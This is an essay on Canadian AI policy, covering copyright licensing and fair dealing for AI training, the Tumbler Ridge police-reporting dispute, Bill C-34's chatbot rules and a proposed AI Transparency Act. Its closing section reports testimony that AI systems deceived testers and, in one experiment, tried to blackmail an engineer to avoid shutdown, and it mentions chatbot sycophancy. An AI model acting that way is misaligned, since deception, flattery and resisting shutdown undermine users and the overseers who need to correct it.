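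The comparison with the news law is weaker in other respects. That law covered platforms that served Canadians wherever their servers were, so Meta could avoid paying only by dropping the news. Copyright is territorial. If a licensing duty covered only copying done in Canada, a developer could train in the United States under American law and still use Canadian novels. Geist fears both that training will move abroad and that developers will exclude Canadian works, but a developer that moves abroad to avoid the duty has less reason to exclude them. Canadian works would be at greater risk if Parliament also applied the duty to foreign models sold in Canada. Even then, a company would have to work out which of the billions of pages it had collected were Canadian, whereas Meta could block a list of news outlets.

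Unlike Meta, Google kept carrying news and paid for it. Geist quotes the publisher Rudyard Griffiths, who complains that outlets taking Google's money must let it scrape all their content, even behind paywalls. These terms are bad for publishers, but they give Google more Canadian content.

In *We need more Canada in the Training Data, but through Licensing* (2025), copyright blogger Hugh Stephens agrees with Geist that training data should include more Canadian content, but argues that developers should license it. He argues that developers make full copies of works to train on them, and that unless fair dealing applies, those copies infringe even if the model never reproduces a line. He denies that having to pay would drive developers away, since they already pay for reliable, curated material. He cites an agreement under which HarperCollins and some of its non-fiction authors would license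 books to Microsoft. He also says Geist misdescribed what creators want, because they are asking Parliament to leave existing law alone rather than impose a mandatory payment.

Stephens argues that an exception would destroy this market, and cites the 2012 expansion of fair dealing as a precedent. After Parliament added education to the permitted purposes that year, schools and universities outside Quebec began dropping their Access Copyright licences. He blames that change for the poor state of Canadian educational publishing.

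The licensing deals support each man on a different point. Geist told senators that licensing was already happening without a new law and that companies will pay where they see value, which is a good reason not to make licences compulsory. But companies have been signing these deals while they could still lose in court, and a copyright exception for AI training would remove that pressure. They would still have to pay for material they could not otherwise get, such as a newspaper's private archive, but a songwriter whose recordings are freely available online would have little left to sell them.

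The deals also do not show that small Canadian publishers would find buyers. A developer that pays HarperCollins for a large catalogue might not bother to negotiate with a poetry press in Moncton. In that case, Geist's prediction would come true for the kind of work that cultural policy tries to protect.

### Disclosure and the right to opt out

Geist proposes disclosure as a response to creators who object to AI training on their work. In 2024 he suggested making it a condition of the copyright exception for training, much as some fair dealing rules require users to credit the source. By 2026 he had made it part of his proposed AI Transparency Act. Companies would have to disclose which works they trained on, and creators who found their work there could ask for its removal. He also wanted an AI version of robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell search engines which pages to avoid.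 Robots.txt worked because search engines sent visitors back to the sites they copied. Chatbots often do not, so site owners need a way to block them while still allowing search engines.

Disclosure of the works used to train AI models has wide support. SOCAN wants it because rights holders cannot license their songs or sue if they do not know that a company used them. The disagreement is over whether a company must ask permission first (opt-in) or may use a work until the rights holder objects (opt-out). Many creators will never hear of either system, so most works will be handled under the default rule.

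Stephens objects that an opt-out reverses the ordinary rule that people ask permission before using someone else's property. He adds that many rights holders lack the technical means to opt out or do not know that they can. An opt-out may also come too late. If a novelist finds her book on a list of works that a company has already used, the company can delete its copy, but removing what the model learned from the book may mean training it again. Nor would a notice on her own website cover a pirated copy elsewhere. Law360's *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies* notes that many participants in the federal consultation preferred voluntary or opt-in licensing.

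Support for opt-outs has also weakened abroad. Geist cites the EU, which permits commercial mining unless the copyright owner has reserved the rights in machine-readable form. But Stephens points to a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that recommended moving to opt-in, and to Australia, which has rejected an exception. In Britain, ministers announced in March that an opt-out was no longer their preferred option, according to a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). Geist told senators that the United States, the EU and Japan all have "very broad" exceptions. That description fits Japan best. The EU's exception is subject to the opt-out, and the United States has no statutory exception for AI training, only fair use, which its courts are still applying to AI.

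### What the courts have decided

In October 2025 Geist told MPs that few lawsuits over training had led to liability, and that the cases suggested training "often qualifies as fair use or fair dealing." He repeated this to senators in April 2026.

That reading rested mainly on two decisions by federal trial judges in California in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had argued their case badly and offered too little evidence. He thought that training on copyright works without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood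 the market with competing works. SOCAN has a similar fear, and Chhabria's reasoning makes competition from a model's outputs relevant to whether its training was lawful.

Geist was right that few companies had been held liable, but one of the two decisions was both a victory for developers and a warning to them. The Anthropic case also matters for the design of an exception. The 2019 committee was thinking of lawfully acquired works in a passage that Geist quoted, but he does not say in his own proposal whether an exception would cover pirated copies.

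On 29 September 2026, an appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over the AI company ROSS Intelligence, a former competitor in legal research, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). ROSS had trained its search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The ruling has limits, because ROSS built a direct rival to Westlaw and, as the court pointed out, its tool retrieved legal material and did not generate new text. But the ruling counts against Geist's assumption that mining leaves owners unharmed because its purpose is not to compete with them, since ROSS mined Westlaw's summaries to compete with Westlaw.

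The larger American cases are unfinished. AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the federal government supports the company, though the court may reject its position. On 4 December a different appeals court revived a suit against OpenAI by the news publisher Raw Story (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI removed copyright information from articles, and the ruling lets it go ahead without deciding who is right.

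No Canadian ruling supports the words "or fair dealing". News organizations including the Globe and Mail, Torstar and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court, and the Superior Court disagreed. The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports that the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in November 2026. After two years, the courts have decided only where the case will be heard. VerticalScope, a Toronto company that runs online forums, sued OpenAI in May 2026. *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content* (Mach, 2026) describes this suit as only the second known copyright claim against OpenAI in Canada outside class actions.

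Geist's advice to wait looks sensible because the American rulings diverge so widely. A statute written after the California decisions might have looked out of date after ROSS. But those rulings are of limited use to Canadian judges, because fair dealing, unlike fair use, covers only listed purposes. Canadian courts read those purposes generously, and a company might call commercial training "research", but no judge has ruled on that argument yet. Waiting could easily take several more years, while developers continue to use the works.

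### What Ottawa has said since

The Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage held seven meetings and heard 43 witnesses before publishing *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* in April 2026. The report recommends that the government make developers disclose their training data, which Geist supports. It also recommends "a clear opt-in consent requirement" for training on copyright works, which he opposes.

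Geist complained that most of the witnesses represented rights holders and cultural industries. He also complained that the committee admitted there was no consensus on how to balance innovation with protection for creators, then recommended what one side had asked for. The committee did admit this, but it does not need a consensus among its witnesses to make a recommendation. Geist's better objection is that an opt-in rule would override fair dealing. The recommendation as written contains no exemption, even for a researcher whose copying is fair.

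The government has not adopted either position. Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026) reports that the national AI strategy, released in June 2026, is about 50 pages long and does not contain the word "copyright", although the AI minister had promised the summer before to address it. Culture minister Marc Miller said in March that he saw no "particular need" to open up copyright law, and that creators should be properly compensated. CFJC Today's *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026) reports that he would not say whether Canada would accept a text and data mining exception in trade talks with the United States. Teresa Scassa suggested that Canada may be too small to set its own course and is waiting to see what larger countries do.

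In practice, the government is following Geist's advice to leave the question to the courts but ignoring his call for an exception. On 19 November 2026, it appointed a 12-member council to advise on AI and culture. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) lists members from Music Publishers Canada, the Directors Guild and the game company Ubisoft, along with Jeremy de Beer of the University of Ottawa. The council will advise on implementing the national strategy, which does not cover copyright.

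## Chatbot rules and the proposed AI Transparency Act

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT several times in June 2025, and the company had banned the account. Employees discussed what else to do, but OpenAI decided that the activity did not meet its standard for telling police, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, summoned the company's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that he was disappointed with them. The justice minister threatened regulation, and British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when AI companies should contact police.

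In his Globe and Mail column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist argued against requiring companies to report more to police. Such a requirement would apply to what users write, whereas debates about regulating chatbots usually concern the software's output, such as dangerous medical advice. Geist thought a reporting duty would push companies to monitor private conversations more closely, and that a low threshold could expose users to police investigations "or worse". He also thought the duty would be hard to confine to chatbots, because email, messaging and cloud storage companies handle the same kind of writing.

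A duty to report does not have to include a duty to monitor. OpenAI was already monitoring, and Parliament could require a company to report only what it has already found. Canada has had a rule like this for child sexual abuse images since 2011. Internet services must notify police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used the service for such an offence, but they do not have to search for offences. Geist's concern about the threshold for reporting is harder to answer. Staff can usually recognize an illegal image, but they have to guess whether a violent message is a plan or a short story, and a company that faces penalties for guessing wrong will report too many people.

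Geist wanted companies to publish their policies first, and the government to develop uniform legal requirements if those policies turned out to be too strict.

### The dispute over the Online Harms Act

The Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, lapsed in January 2025 along with Bill C-27. After the shooting, some people wanted the government to revive it and add chatbots. Geist told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in March that the idea was "ill-conceived". The bill exempted private messages and did not require services to proactively search for harmful content. The government had added those protections after critics attacked its first proposals, and Geist said extending the act to chatbots would mean gutting them.

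Owen and Hayes made the opposite case in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a paper for McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Besides Tumbler Ridge, they pointed to January 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to generate millions of sexualized images of women and children without consent. In both cases an American company made the safety decisions alone, and no Canadian regulator had the power to examine them. Owen and Hayes wanted the government to bring back the act's main parts immediately and include consumer chatbots. Companies would have to assess risks, publish plans to reduce them, follow design standards for children and answer to an independent regulator. They described Canada as the only G7 country with neither a digital safety regulator nor an online harms law, presumably counting state laws such as California's for the United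 States.

They agree with Geist about reporting to the police, warning that starting with compulsory reporting would raise privacy and Charter problems and neglect how companies design their products. Unlike him, they don't think disclosure is enough to begin with. Grok supports their view, since publishing xAI's safety policy would not have stopped anyone from making the images. Much of what they propose would not threaten private messages, because a company can test its own model and change how it responds without reading anyone's conversations.

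### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbots

Bill C-34 keeps the exemption for private messages and sets separate duties for chatbots. In *Everything All At Once*, published the day the government tabled the bill, Geist called these duties reasonable and compared them with laws in California and New York.

Section 51 is the most direct response to Tumbler Ridge. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis help. The help must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a person.

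Section 53 requires companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot will pose as a human or as a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. They must also reduce the risk that it will encourage suicide or violence, or use manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may lead someone to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality.

The bill largely follows Geist's advice on police reporting. An operator's public safety plan must give the criteria and process, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify police about content suggesting a risk of death or serious injury. The words "if any" mean that a company with no policy could comply by saying so. The plan must also give the number of notifications and their circumstances. After five years, a review will consider whether to make notification compulsory.

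The crisis duty involves some monitoring, since software must check users' messages for signs of danger. But users have already chosen to send those messages to software, and the referral can work without anyone at the company reading them.

The bill sets no minimum age for chatbots. Geist had argued in May that banning children from them would be even worse than banning children from social media. Section 22 could still lead to age checks, since it applies to any regulated service that has reasonable grounds to suspect it provides access to pornography.

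### Which chatbots the bill would cover

Geist objects mainly to the chatbot rules' definition, which covers an AI system "capable of being used", over several interactions or sessions, "to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user". The relationship may resemble friendship, intimacy or therapy. According to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the system must also communicate over the internet, be available on a public website or application, converse in ordinary language and generate answers that are not fully predetermined.

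Suppose a woman uses a general assistant for spreadsheets at work and talks to it most evenings about her divorce. The assistant remembers earlier sessions, asks how the meeting with her lawyer went and tries to comfort her. It fits the definition, and would even if she had only asked about spreadsheets, because the definition is based on what the system can do. A companion app that sells users a simulated girlfriend fits too, and it would also fit a narrower definition based on the product's purpose.

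Geist would prefer that the bill determine which chatbots it covers by their purpose. He expects the current wording to cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and every other general assistant that remembers past sessions. The bill excludes only systems that "exclusively serve a purpose specified in the regulations". Those regulations do not exist yet, so a company that makes a chatbot for tax questions cannot tell whether the chatbot will be exempt.

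But a test of purpose could exclude ChatGPT, the product that prompted the law, because it is not a companion app. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT, and so did the 16-year-old American whose parents blamed it for his suicide, a case Geist mentions in his column. Geist's argument about the exemptions is stronger, because Parliament could list them in the act without giving up the broad definition.

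The definition may be too narrow in one respect. As arcanistzed points out, it does not clearly cover AI plush toys and learning robots, because a child talks to a device and not to a website or application. Even a service that fits the definition may not be regulated. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that regulation can also depend on the number of users, and the government has not set the threshold. A companion app with a few thousand users could fall below it.

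### Fifty decisions for cabinet and the Commission

Geist has counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet or to the Digital Safety Commission. Matters still open include which services the law covers, which design features they must use to protect children, and how a social media platform can earn an exemption from the ban on accounts for under-16s. The law firm BD&P also notes in its summary, *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, that the law's scope will depend largely on future regulations.

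During the October debate in the House, one MP defended leaving detail to a regulator by saying that a bill settling every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Geist found that implausible. There are better reasons for the approach. The Commission could audit companies, learn from complaints and revise its guidance as chatbots change. It would have to consider freedom of expression, equality and privacy when it wrote guidelines. The chatbot rules are also more complete than AIDA was, since a company can start building what section 51 requires today.

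These reasons apply best to technical questions, such as what counts as a suitable crisis service, and do not explain why cabinet should decide which companies must obey the law. The Commission's powers are also a concern, because it would write rules, enforce them and grant exemptions. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked the heritage committee in November to strengthen the Commission's independence and to build protection for users' rights into companies' safety plans, as Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

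People who work on AI safety have been fairly positive about the bill. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step but thought its effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Section 53 covers only part of that problem, because a chatbot that praises a ruinous business plan may do harm without making anyone emotionally dependent on it.

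### The debate in Parliament

In October, MPs argued mostly about the social media ban. One Liberal described it as a ban on social media content for children, while another said the bill used an "earned exemption model". Geist replied that the bill contains no criteria or timeline for exemptions, so platforms would have to check everyone's age first and might receive an exemption later.

At committee, Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary made a similar point and advised MPs to delay the ban until the Commission can review safety plans. According to MediaPolicy.ca, she also wanted the act to require those plans to address addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and "interactive safeguards". Her amendment would move at least one important decision from the regulator back to Parliament. The culture minister, Marc Miller, repeatedly said he was open to amendments but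 did not take up this one.

MediaPolicy.ca expects the ban and the definition of hate speech to dominate the amendments. Geist had warned in June that this could happen to a bill covering so many subjects. He recalled that arguments over speech offences had held up Bill C-63 until there was no time left to pass it. This time the government has a majority, so the greater danger for the chatbot rules may be that they pass without much scrutiny.

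### The AI Transparency Act

Geist proposed his own statute to the House industry committee in March 2026, and described it more fully to a Senate committee in April. The AI Transparency Act would require companies to:

- publish their policies on user safety, including when they go beyond flagging content or banning a user
- disclose which works are in their language models
- report each year on demands from governments and police that target users or content

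The first requirement overlaps with Bill C-34 but could also apply to AI companies that C-34 does not regulate. Geist told senators that it "should not take a meeting with company executives" for a minister to learn a company's policy on contacting police. He did not name a regulator or a penalty in either opening statement, a significant omission because weak enforcement is one of his oldest complaints about Canadian privacy law.

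The third requirement would show how often the authorities seek information about people who use AI. This fits with Geist's interest in Bill C-22, the federal lawful access bill, which covers how police and intelligence agencies obtain data from communications companies. In a November episode of his podcast, Geist (2026) discussed with Udbhav Tiwari why the messaging service Signal may leave Canada over the bill's rules on encryption and on keeping metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Chatbot companies may hold the full text of what a person asked, which is more revealing than metadata. An annual count would help the public see whether police routinely used such records. It would not limit what police could demand, and it would miss any demand a company was legally forbidden to reveal.

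Geist's yearly reports would also complement C-34, which counts cases where a company contacts police on its own initiative, by counting cases where the authorities approach the company.

### The government's consultation

In July 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) opened a public consultation on AI transparency. Its discussion paper, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, covers five areas: AI-generated content, interactions with AI, information about AI systems, serious incidents, and AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). Geist (2026) responded to all five in September in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* and built his recommendations around the same three requirements.

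Geist argued that the labelling rule in C-34 does not fully solve the problem of misleading AI-generated content. The rule applies to regulated social media services, not to the companies whose tools generate the content. It would not cover a scammer who phones an accountant in the cloned voice of her boss. California, the EU, South Korea and China already require AI companies to help people detect generated content, although a determined scammer can often remove the marks that identify it.

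The discussion paper illustrates the problem of undisclosed chatbots with a case from May 2026. A Toronto man who wanted to sell his car back to a dealership negotiated by text with "Quinn", who offered him $27,162.79. A sales consultant then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the dealership would pay at most $20,000. The dealership honoured the original offer after he went to the media. C-34 might not protect customers in similar cases, because a dealership's chatbot may have too few users or serve an exempt purpose. None of Geist's three main requirements would have made the dealership disclose that Quinn was a chatbot, but his submission's description of transparency also includes disclosing where AI is used.

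For automated decisions about people, Geist pointed to the delays in Bill C-36, which he does not expect to improve transparency before 2030.

His proposal fits the third area best. Developers often publish documents about what their models can do but rarely give details of the training data. The EU requires a summary of that data, and Geist wants to go further by letting creators find out whether a particular work is in a model.

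The three requirements are less useful for incidents and agents. The public can read a safety policy to learn what a company intends to do, but they need an incident report to learn what went wrong. The EU and California require companies to report some serious incidents to authorities. The paper also describes aviation's confidential reporting system, which protects people from most liability so that they will admit mistakes. Users of agents need a record of what the software did and what it had permission to do, which a published policy on contacting police doesn't provide. The paper gives the example of an agent that is supposed to buy one package of twelve items but buys twelve packages.

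The Canadian Bar Association instead asked for proportionate rules based on risk and opposed labelling every use of AI, according to CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026). The government's paper raises a related concern that people will ignore notices if they see too many. Geist's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it asks companies to publish information rather than label every conversation. The association's principle would still help decide who has to publish. OpenAI can easily produce an annual report on police demands, but the same duty would make little sense for a dentist whose website has a booking bot. Geist told MPs in March that risk-based analysis "may have a role to play" in future rules, though he opposed reviving AIDA.

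The consultation may not lead to a statute. The law firm Miller Thomson notes that the government could choose guidance, voluntary codes or technical standards instead. The department has promised a "What We Heard" report. Geist told MPs that the reports from the previous AI consultation felt more like "what we want you to think we heard".

### What disclosure would have changed

If the AI Transparency Act had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have published its standard for contacting police. Its staff would probably still have made the same decision when they applied that standard to the shooter's conversations. Disclosure could have changed the outcome only if someone had read the standard, objected to the word "imminent" and persuaded OpenAI or Parliament to lower the threshold in time. Publishing the standard could also have shown dangerous users what to avoid writing.

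After the shooting, disclosure would have been more useful. Ministers would have known OpenAI's policy without calling a meeting. They could then have asked whether the company had followed it, which is the test Geist thinks they should use to judge it.

The crisis duty in C-34 might have been more likely to help, because it applies during the conversation. Its effect would have depended on whether the shooter expressed an intention to kill or only an interest in violence, and on whether the shooter accepted the referral. A compulsory reporting rule with a lower threshold could have given police a warning about eight months before the attack, though nobody can know what they would have done with it. Geist concedes that, in hindsight, reporting would have been better than just banning the account. Under his approach, companies will sometimes fail to pass on a warning that mattered, but everyone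 else will have more privacy.

Disclosure would do even less about the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside Geist in March, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AI systems had behaved deceptively and tried to preserve themselves in experiments, once by attempting to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. He also warned about cyberattacks and systems that could escape human control. A company cannot disclose deception it has not detected, and a list of the books in a model's training data does not show whether the model will follow instructions.

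Bengio also asked for transparency, but about how companies manage the risks of building and releasing their systems. California already requires large developers to publish this kind of information, and Parliament could write Geist's first requirement broadly enough to include it. Bengio also wanted companies to demonstrate that their systems will not cause harms scientists can anticipate, as builders of bridges and planes must, and he wanted regulators to be able to intervene. This would give a regulator grounds to stop a dangerous release, which disclosure alone would not. Deciding what counts as a demonstration would be difficult, since Bengio told MPs that companies cannot mathematically guarantee how their systems will behave. Parliament would probably have to leave much of that decision to a regulator, the kind of delegation Geist criticized in AIDA and again in C-34.
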